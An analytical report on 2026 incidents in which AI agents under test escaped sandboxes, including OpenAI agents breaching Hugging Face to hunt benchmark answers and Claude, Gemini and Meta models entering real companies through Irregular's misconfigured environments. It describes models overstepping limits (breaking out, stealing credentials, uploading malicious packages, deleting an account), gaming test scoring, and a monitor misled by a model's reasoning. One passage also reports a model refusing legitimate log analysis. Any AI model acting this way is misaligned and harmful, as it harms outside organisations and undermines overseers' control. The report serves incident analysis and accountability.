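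Five cases can't prove a general rule, and these are unusually prominent. Providers also have other reasons to protect customers, such as the fear of losing them. But none of the official findings establishes that a provider has to pay when customers don't use a safe option it offers, which is the situation most like an open application on a rented platform.

### "The platform was not compromised"

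AWS, Snowflake and Salesforce all used some version of this defence, as did Modal in July 2026. It can be true and useful. If the failure is confined to one customer's settings, other customers don't need to assume that an intruder can get into their systems too. Microsoft could not offer that reassurance after the Exchange Online intrusion, because the stolen key could have opened almost any account.

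A provider's failure to find evidence of a breach is less reassuring when its records are incomplete. Snowflake said that it had "not identified evidence" of a breach of its platform, which is a weaker claim than saying that there was no breach. Its claim is fairly convincing because two outside firms, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, investigated and agreed. Microsoft also found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system, yet spies had one of its keys. Microsoft examined 46 theories of how they got the key, but still did not know when the Board finished its review nine months after the discovery. It lacked the logs that could have shown how the key was taken.

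Microsoft's public statements made this worse. In September 2023 it said the key had most probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. It told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers were using the explanation to judge whether Microsoft had fixed the problem.

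A provider can accurately say that its platform was sound and still leave out its own design choices. Nobody had broken Snowflake's platform, and its settings were correct by Snowflake's own standards, but Snowflake had designed the software to accept a password alone. The defence addresses only whether the provider's component malfunctioned. A court considering negligence would ask something closer to whether the provider could have prevented the theft at a reasonable cost.

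Modal's position in July 2026 was stronger than Snowflake's in one respect, because its customer had apparently opened a sandbox that was closed by default, whereas Snowflake's customers had only failed to add a protection. But Modal's defence covers less. It explains why other Modal customers were safe but doesn't address the harm to Hugging Face, which was not a Modal customer.

### An attacker with an owner

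All of these attackers started outside the systems they entered, and no responsible organisation was in charge of them. No employer or supervisor could have been expected to contain Thompson or Moucka. The Chinese spies may have had superiors, but those superiors presumably wanted the intrusion to succeed. In the earlier formula, the chance of exit was already 100%, and only the weaknesses outside could be reduced. Investigators divided fault among providers, customers and suppliers because only they could be expected to do better.

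A model that gets out of a test does have an organisation in charge of it. The lab chose to run the test, knew that the model could hack, and could have made exit less likely. Dividing fault as in the Snowflake case would put the blame on the owner of the open application and perhaps its host, and would leave out the lab, which had the most control. The cloud cases are a better guide to how owners and hosts should share the remaining blame after the lab has taken its part.

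Capital One's weak firewall exposed the bank's own applicants, and the bank paid for it, so it had a strong reason to fix its systems. But when attackers use a system as a stepping stone to reach others, its owner mostly endangers strangers. Neither the OCC's order nor the Capital One settlement deals with that situation.

An AI incident may be easier to reconstruct than a human break-in, because a lab can record every command its model issues. OpenAI had its own records to search after the July 2026 incident, while Microsoft could not ask the spies where they found its key.

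## How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI's agents got from the test to Hugging Face's servers through one company's software, credentials that strangers had left in public, and an application that somebody was running on Modal. OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published a reconstruction of the attack. The two accounts give enough detail to work out who owned each link and, in most cases, whether the agents could have reached Hugging Face without it.

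### A test with one way out

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a standard set of test tasks that involve exploiting flaws in software. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some of those may have no solution. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat.

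Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 of these agents had unauthorised contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

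The sandbox had no direct internet connection. It could reach only the package service, which OpenAI ran on its own machines using JFrog software. OpenAI later established that agents used a zero-day in the service to open an outside website just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Lampson's rule was meant to prevent this kind of transitive access.

Apart from the package service, the network barrier seems to have worked. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent got out through the package service instead.

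### Strangers' accounts and an open application

The same day, an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions came across a web application for CyberGym, an older benchmark by the same UC Berkeley researchers. A customer was running the application on Modal. Seetharaman, Satter and Cai (2026) of Reuters were the first to name Modal, and Axios' *Scoop* then reported the connection to CyberGym. Modal would not comment on that connection, and neither Modal nor OpenAI has named the customer.

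The agent searched the application for a solution that an earlier test run might have left there. It found nothing useful, but it gained full control of the container, the isolated compartment in which the application ran. Agents continued to use the container as a base outside OpenAI's network.

The agent found this machine while looking for material about its own test, not while scanning the internet for badly secured machines. The application was related to the test, and the agent might never have entered an equally open one on an unrelated subject. This complicates the idea that a model will enter whichever outside system is weakest.

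The two companies' timelines differ on when the agents took over the application. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first command Hugging Face recovered that shows full control of an outside sandbox to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI says agents first ran code there at 08:30 and first had full control at 11:34. Either one set of records is incomplete or the companies are describing different events.

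Also on 9 July, agents found a credential for someone's storage account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1. The credential had leaked earlier and was in a public archive. Agents stored files and further credentials in the account until 13 July. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the site. All 14 allowed their holder to add or change content there.

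By late July, OpenAI had counted four accounts outside Hugging Face that agents had used during the incident, each on a different service. Agents had only read data from two of the four accounts.

### The weekend inside Hugging Face

Early on Saturday 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset that exploited a zero-day flaw in how Hugging Face's servers process uploads. A server returned internal files, including credentials for the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Later that day, a second zero-day flaw let agents run their own commands on those systems.

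Within another 13 hours, agents had gone from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

The harm to Hugging Face's users was small by comparison. According to a Hugging Face summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read concerned search queries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

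The models had enough access to do far more damage, and what limited it was partly their own behavior rather than any barrier. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that whenever the models sent a destructive request to a cloud service, they asked the service only to simulate it (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

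Hugging Face believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal test solutions. OpenAI says most of the agents already had the right answers, because they had worked out how the benchmark generates them, but they believed the scoring would also check how they had reached those answers. By its account, many attacked Hugging Face to find a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

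### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission | The people who later handled the July incidents did not know how serious it was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
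| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service, which had failed under the load | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Hugging Face cut off its access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was safe |
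| 19 July | A tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of the package service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in public | |

OpenAI had several chances to act before anything happened to Hugging Face. Its decision to continue after the alert of 27 June is the hardest to explain, because staff had correctly identified the test behind the activity and seen that agents were using the package service to move around the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) featured that decision prominently. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the summary it published the same day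 that they "should have".

OpenAI noticed nothing in the three days between the exit on 8 July and the first break-in at Hugging Face. It already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI has since concluded that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

The alert of 19 July concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, not on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had shut the agents out on 13 July, but they were still active in OpenAI's systems. In the hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, the agents read 956 credentials and other secrets that OpenAI kept in the cloud. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

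OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations almost by accident. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. As Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its intruder had used them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI identified its models as the likely attackers 12 days after they first got out.

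Hugging Face was much quicker, though its response had gaps too. The agents' early probing produced signals that were each too weak to reach a responder, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* points out that Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. The worst of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

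Hugging Face then reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour, most of which failed. The true number is probably higher, because this figure covers only the actions investigators could recover. One of their main sources of evidence was the Modal application that the agents had used as a stepping stone. The investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from it while shutting the intruder out, and matched them against Hugging Face's own logs.

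Hugging Face began analyzing the logs with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack material. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it said would normally take days. A victim without that option might not have finished the analysis by the time OpenAI called.

### How much outsiders could check

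Almost everything the public knows about OpenAI's missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents behaved. Their investigation gives the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents.

The independence of that investigation is debatable. The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read came from the last week of that period. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what they published. The earlier incidents in training, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

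In the investigation's favour, METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and the researchers had about 1,300 full records of agents' runs. OpenAI also twice invited them back after they raised questions or pointed out gaps in the data. They reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other labs from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their drafting decisions.

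Their work is good evidence of how large the attack was, but it cannot confirm OpenAI's account of 27 June. Forlini (2026) also points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether different wording might have kept the agents on their task.

### Does "misconfiguration" cover the application on Modal?

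OpenAI's findings support Modal's position that its platform was not compromised. OpenAI found no sign that its agents had got beyond one customer's container.

Hugging Face first described the base as a code-evaluation sandbox on "a third-party provider's infrastructure", in a passage Willison (2026) quoted on 28 July. By the next day it had revised its account to clarify that nobody had hacked Modal and that a Modal user had left the application unsecured.

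It is less clear whether the customer had misconfigured the application, because the missing login may have been deliberate. Modal said the customer had designed the application to run code from anyone on the internet, and a public benchmark could have a reason to accept submissions from strangers.

Modal told Axios, and OpenAI confirmed, that the customer's code also had a flaw. The program already ran code from anyone, so presumably it was supposed to limit what each submission could do and the agent got past those limits, but neither Modal nor OpenAI has explained this.

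The public record also leaves it unclear whether the application required a login. OpenAI states that it did not, but its own timeline mentions an access key for the application, and Willison's summary of OpenAI's talk at a security conference describes the key as weak. The key may have protected only some functions.

"Misconfiguration" better describes the container's outbound access. A program that checks benchmark submissions would not normally need to contact Hugging Face's internal systems or forward requests to other services. If the customer never thought about outbound access, leaving it unrestricted was a misconfiguration in the ordinary sense.

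Misconfiguration was at most part of what went wrong. A tool that checks cloud settings could have reported the missing login and the unrestricted traffic, but the customer might have dismissed the login warning because the application was supposed to be public. The tool would probably have missed the flaw in the code.

### The links inside OpenAI

Some links mattered more than others, because removing one would have done little if the agents had a substitute. Public accounts can't prove what would have happened without a given link, but the agents' earlier attempts and failures give some idea.

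Without the package service's internet connection, the agents in this test would probably have stayed contained. The agent that took over its virtual machine on 9 July had already defeated one barrier, but OpenAI's network controls still stopped it from connecting directly to the internet. In May, some agents had reached the internet through a service for viewing web pages, but OpenAI had deliberately given them web access for a different kind of work. It reports no comparable route in the ExploitGym runs. The package service's connection belonged to OpenAI, which could have loaded the packages in advance and then disconnected the service. OpenAI removed the service from its research sandboxes after the incident, so the tests evidently did not depend on it.

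The particular flaw in JFrog's software mattered much less. Agents had reached the internet through the same service in May by exploiting a different flaw, and in late June they used another to take over the service. OpenAI blocked the June flaw when it rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Willison counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff in the notes for JFrog's corrected version.

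JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) concludes that repair speed is now the leading factor in security, and notes that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Quick repairs do protect JFrog's other customers from reported flaws. But OpenAI's agents were finding new flaws about as fast as people could fix the old ones, so a quicker patch for the June flaw would not have prevented the exit in July.

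JFrog also mentions an upload credential that had been "left behind" in the service and that agents used in unintended ways. OpenAI, not JFrog, had chosen to give its agents a shared credential so that they could install packages. That credential doesn't seem to have been essential to the July exit, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from new test runs by 6 July.

According to JFrog, the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that runs AI models). At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost $6 million. A single attempt by an agent costs very little, but OpenAI was paying for an enormous number of them. Few criminals could have afforded a search for flaws on that scale in July 2026.

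### The links that belonged to strangers

The 14 tokens belonged to Hugging Face users who had no connection with the test. At least one of the tokens let agents upload the dataset that exploited Hugging Face's first flaw. Agents had found similar tokens before. On 13 May, one agent used an exposed token to look for a missing file, and on 26 May others found six more, in work that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack. So if these users had been more careful, agents would quite likely have found somebody else's token. They might not even have needed one, since anyone can open a Hugging Face account, although OpenAI does not describe any agent trying this.

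Hugging Face was better placed to remove this link than any of the users, because it had issued the tokens and hosted the dataset that contained them. It could have searched public datasets for working tokens and cancelled any it found. But OpenAI reports that an agent had to reconstruct the tokens before they worked, so an ordinary search for complete tokens could have missed them.

The storage account at Organization 1 was the easiest part of the attack to replace. The agents needed somewhere on the internet to put files, and they were already using public text-sharing websites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. If the account's owner had cancelled the leaked credential in time, the attack would probably have gone ahead with little change. Cancelling it might have hindered the investigation more, because OpenAI's staff found the credentials that connected the two cases in that account.

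Hugging Face considers the application on Modal the base for the entire campaign. Agents ran commands and relayed traffic from it for more than four days. Modal's statement does not indicate when Modal or the customer first noticed the agents.

The agents had alternatives to the application. In the unrelated work of 26 May, they had used exposed tokens to set up a relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service, so they could create a base without finding one already open. They could also send requests to outside sites through OpenAI's package service. Other copies of CyberGym may also have been available. The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) reports that, according to one of the benchmark's creators, many copies exist because developers use them for testing. Nobody has reported how many were open to strangers.

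MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the agents changing routes and rebuilding their access each time defenders closed a path. All of this suggests that a login on the Modal application would have delayed the attack on Hugging Face but not prevented it.

One part of the damage, the theft of some private source code, may have depended on the open application. Agents used stolen credentials to connect the application's container to Hugging Face's private network, as if it were an employee's computer, and then copied code that was not accessible from outside. This required a machine they fully controlled, so the package service, which could only fetch things on their behalf, would have been a poor replacement. It is unclear whether a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service would have been enough.

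### Hugging Face's own defences

Hugging Face was the target, so its own flaws were harder for the agents to replace than flaws in the systems they went through to reach it. If its servers had processed uploaded datasets safely, the agents would still have had the 14 users' accounts, but they would have needed another way into the systems behind them. Fixing any one flaw would not have been enough, because the agents had found two that gave them credentials and control, and another way to make a server reveal part of its memory.

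The flaws let agents in, but Hugging Face's internal permissions determined how far they could go. In one run, a GPT-5.6 agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials and used them to request information about the wider cluster, but the request was denied. Elsewhere, credentials that agents took from one machine gave them access to other clusters, code repositories and the company's messaging system. Narrower permissions would probably have kept more of the intrusion on the machines where it began.

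Hugging Face considers the weaknesses ordinary and says a skilled person could have found them, but it thinks AI agents make them more dangerous because agents test more paths and replace failed ones faster. Every company that processes files from the public faces the same risk. Hugging Face could reasonably have prepared for such an attacker, and to some extent it had, since it caught this one. It could not have known that the attacker would come from one of its own customers.

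### The decision to keep testing

If OpenAI had suspended its cyber evaluations on 27 June, or had waited after 5 July until it understood what the agents had been doing, the July runs would not have taken place and the other links in the chain would not have mattered. Stopping the tests would have delayed OpenAI's research somewhat, but the agents could not have found a way round that decision.

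Closing the route through the package service in May might also have made the persistent research model less inclined to look for a way out. OpenAI was still training the model in June, while agents could reach the internet through that service. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and using tools in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. It has not directly tested whether closing the route would have had this effect, and the model could have learned the behaviour from other tasks.

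Schneier asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. The comparison is fair in that both experiments got out of control, but Robert Morris, then a student, released the worm on purpose, while nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted agents to leave the sandbox. Carelessness is a more plausible charge than intent, and the most important evidence for it would be what the on-call staff knew on 27 June and why they thought the run could continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons.

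## Test environments left connected to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to reach Hugging Face. In tests that the security-testing firm Irregular ran for four AI labs in 2026, models got online through a connection that should have been closed.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began a review of 141,006 test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations, and in August it found a seventh. Irregular had built all of these tests. Claude's instructions wrongly said that it had no internet access, and they did not limit where it could look for the flag.

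### The organisations that Claude entered

Four of the seven runs hit the same company, whose name happened to match one Irregular had invented for a test. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the fictional company without finding the flag, then came across the real company's web application. The model downloaded every user's email address, read private data and deleted a user's account. In July, Anthropic mentioned stolen credentials and several hundred rows of data, but it did not disclose the deletion until September.

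Anthropic has not said which weaknesses let Claude into this company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the site lacked several common security practices, and most advanced models could easily exploit it.

The second victim was a security company that ran a malicious package Claude Mythos 5 had published on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages on purpose to check them for malware. The victim's scanner exposed working credentials to the package, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database.

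The company routinely ran untrusted code but had apparently not kept credentials away from it, a precaution Modal recommends to its own customers. Claude needed a leak from only one system, and Anthropic reports none from the other 14.

The third incident began when a test environment automatically shut down a target after 24 hours. An unreleased Claude research model looked for a replacement and scanned about 9,000 targets. It tried to get into several machines and succeeded with one, whose owner had left credentials on a debugging page that anyone could open. The owner had no connection with the test, but its machine had a network address close to that of the missing target. The model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped.

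The model tried to enter only a few of the systems it scanned and might have entered more if it had continued, so the result doesn't mean that only one system in 9,000 was weak.

The fourth incident, which was the earliest, occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its target by assigning it a network address that another machine was already using. It determined that it could no longer complete the task and tried to quit. A configuration error in Anthropic's testing software prevented it from quitting, and it tried seven more times.

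Claude then found a file containing a password on an outsider's machine. It used the password to take control of the machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It also changed the machine's settings to make access easier, further weakening its already poor security. The run ended only when Claude reached its token limit.

In three of the four incidents, Claude targeted outsiders after it got stuck or lost its original target. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could quit without penalty if the environment failed. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working way to quit might therefore have protected the third and fourth victims even with the connection open.

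### How the connection stayed open

The way out differed between tests. The container in the Opus 4.7 test had a direct internet connection. The research model got out through its target machines, which were online, and the Opus 4.6 version used the same route. Mythos 5 gained access with credentials it found inside the test. Checking whether the model's own machine could connect directly to the internet might have caught the first problem but missed the others.

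Anthropic attributes the internet access to both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These explanations differ slightly. A misunderstanding could mean that someone at one company deliberately allowed access while the other company expected the test to be offline, whereas a misconfiguration of the kind Anthropic describes means that nobody intended the connection to be open. Irregular says it made access available unintentionally, but it also promises clearer communication about how each test is set up. Neither company has explained who set up the connection or why.

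Each run that included an intrusion involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, yet neither of the first two organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed anything. Anthropic had a record of the January run but did not find the break-in until August.

### Why six in 141,006 is not an escape rate

Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but the rate was higher among runs with a live internet connection. Anthropic selected runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Not all of them had a live connection, and Anthropic has not published how many did. If 2,000 did, for example, the break-in rate among them would be 0.3%, about 70 times the overall rate.

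The six cases are also break-ins rather than exits. Any run with an open connection counts as an exit, even if the model solved its task without looking beyond its target. The count of six doesn't show how many models noticed the connection and left it alone, or went online without entering anyone's system.

Four of the six came from one test with an unlucky company name, so they are closer to one accident repeated four times than to four independent ones. A different name might have prevented all four.

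The first review also missed a set of runs with internet access, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the transcripts overlooked them. Staff found the omission while assembling records for METR, and the seventh run was in that set. Adding it to the original six would give another misleading rate unless the other missed runs were also added to the 141,006.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is better evidence that Anthropic has found its most serious cases, though an AI reviewer can be misled. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 run, the system flagged about 1% of the model's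 actions, because the model's written reasoning misled it into treating everything as simulated. With the reasoning hidden, the system flagged about half.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases of Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the affected sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

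Irregular reports fewer than one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations. It does not say how many simulations it ran or how many of them were online, so this figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

### The same supplier at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident in its tests. In that case too, an invented company's name matched a real domain. According to OpenAI (2026), the model mistook the real website for part of the exercise, appeared to exploit a basic flaw, and used credentials it had found to operate the site. Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's data.

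Meta's case became public on 5 August. Its model Muse Spark had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. A Meta spokesperson told CNN, in a statement Willison quoted, that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had let the model get online.

Google did not disclose its incidents until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had guessed credentials and found public information online, and that it stopped in all three cases. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, adds that Gemini guessed the passwords in one case and found working ones in a public database in the other two. Although the headline describes a sandbox breakout, Kitson attributes the incidents to the same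 faults at Irregular that affected the other labs.

| Lab | Organisations entered | Weakness outside | Did the model stop on finding that the target was real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four | Weak or exposed passwords, missing logins, a scanner that exposed credentials | One model did; three did not |
| OpenAI | One | A basic flaw and credentials that the model found | Not disclosed |
| Meta | One | An unspecified vulnerability | Not disclosed |
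| Google | Three | A guessable password; passwords in a public database | Yes, according to Google |

The total may be lower than nine, because some labs' models probably attacked the same company. Irregular says the incident involved a few of its customers and that different models targeted the domain with the matching name. Inside the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, which had poor security, Claude also found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI systems left behind.

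Google had known about its cases since July. It told the Journal that it hadn't considered them worth disclosing because its model had done no harm and had stopped each time. Without press reports, the public might still think that Irregular's error had affected fewer labs. Outsiders who relied on public statements to check whether they were at risk would have had incomplete information for weeks.

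When labs share a supplier, their failures happen together. Suppose four labs test independently, and each has a 10% chance of leaving a connection open in a given six months. All four would leave one open in the same period only once in 10,000 periods. If all four used one supplier with the same 10% chance of error, they would all have an open connection once in ten periods. The average number of failures per lab is the same in both cases.

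Sharing a tester also had a benefit, because a repair at Irregular protected every lab that used it. Anthropic's search led Irregular to problems in its tests for Anthropic's competitors. Four labs with separate environments would each have had to find and close their own connections. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

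### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular published its findings in mid-August. It said that it normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but that it missed this one through "human oversight" because the real domain was not widely known. It argued that all the public disclosures concerned one underlying issue from a single test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents".

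This is hard to reconcile with what Irregular's customers have said. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario and that the fourth came from another challenge. Neither the malicious package nor the scan of 9,000 targets began with a fictional company name that matched a real one. Kitson reports such a match in all three of Google's cases. Irregular may mean that a single fault left all these tests connected to the internet, but that would not make them one scenario.

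Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The distinction matters to the victims because each has its own intrusion to investigate. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* also notes that Irregular never gave a total number of incidents. Woodward thought Irregular could also mislead readers by saying it had no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems. Irregular's customers are the AI labs, not the companies that the models attacked.

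The explanation for the matching name is also unclear. Irregular blames a mistake, says the domain was obscure, and recommends repeated checks because people register new domains all the time. Woodward pointed out that repeated checks would directly address only the problem of newly registered domains, and Irregular does not say whether this domain was new.

Irregular's post says that the affected outsiders were notified, contrary to The Record's criticism that Irregular did not disclose whether it had notified them. But the post gives no dates for the incidents or measures that would let anyone outside Irregular check the repairs. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also found few details of how Irregular had fixed the problem.

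Irregular's strongest defence is that the incidents were hard to detect. Its tests ask models to carry out attacks, so its logs are full of them and ordinary security software raises alarms about nearly everything. The incidents were also rare and usually began hundreds of turns into a run. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied that this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services". It is difficult to sort permitted attacks from forbidden ones. But if an environment is supposed to be offline, any successful connection to the internet is a fault, and it can be detected without judging what the model was trying to do.

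Irregular also argues, as AISI did, that some tests need internet access to be realistic, but that doesn't excuse an open connection in tests the labs believed were offline. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures".

Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

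### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Irregular maintains that the name-matching incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's behavior. In July, Anthropic took a fairly similar view of its own incidents, which it considered closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. It reasoned that people had told Claude the internet was unavailable, so Claude arguably had good reason to think the systems it found were simulated. But Anthropic admitted that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were "short of ideal behavior".

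By the end of August, Anthropic had added the models' behaviour to the causes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames an operational security failure and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other was a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic called these two problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

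Several experiments with Mythos 5 led to this change. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have reduced those actions. Only telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading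 the package.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had agreed to take part. It acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays. Evidence that the business was genuine made almost no difference, but a notice on the company's own system saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%. In nearly all of those cases, the model only read pages or data. Such a notice could have limited the damage, but companies should not have to rely on intruders obeying one.

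When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment the model recognised the real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. That also makes its original decision to stop less reassuring, though Anthropic had cited it in July as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. Google has published no comparable test of Gemini, so nobody outside Google can tell whether its three stops reflect reliable behaviour or chance.

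Anthropic has not found a single root cause, but it now calls one training decision a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more prone to misbehave. It had trained a version on impossible tasks, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure, but it released a version without that training, partly because staff found it more usable. In a later simulation of a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they said, correctly, that the environment was fake.

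The new explanation adds a second cause. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline. But an open connection would have been much less dangerous with a model that reliably checked whether it had permission.

Nearly all the evidence about Claude's behaviour comes from Anthropic, the company that makes it. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, but it does not seem to have published its findings by early December. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an outside assessment for METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it covers a different document, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that document.

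### An evaluation partner inside the lab's boundary

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It later admitted that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. For Irregular's tests, it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which it had not verified.

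Under Lampson's rule, a lab that gives a model to an outside firm must either confine that firm's environment or trust it. Anthropic trusted that Irregular's environment was offline. A connection test from each machine in the exercise would probably have shown that it wasn't, without anyone needing to find a zero-day.

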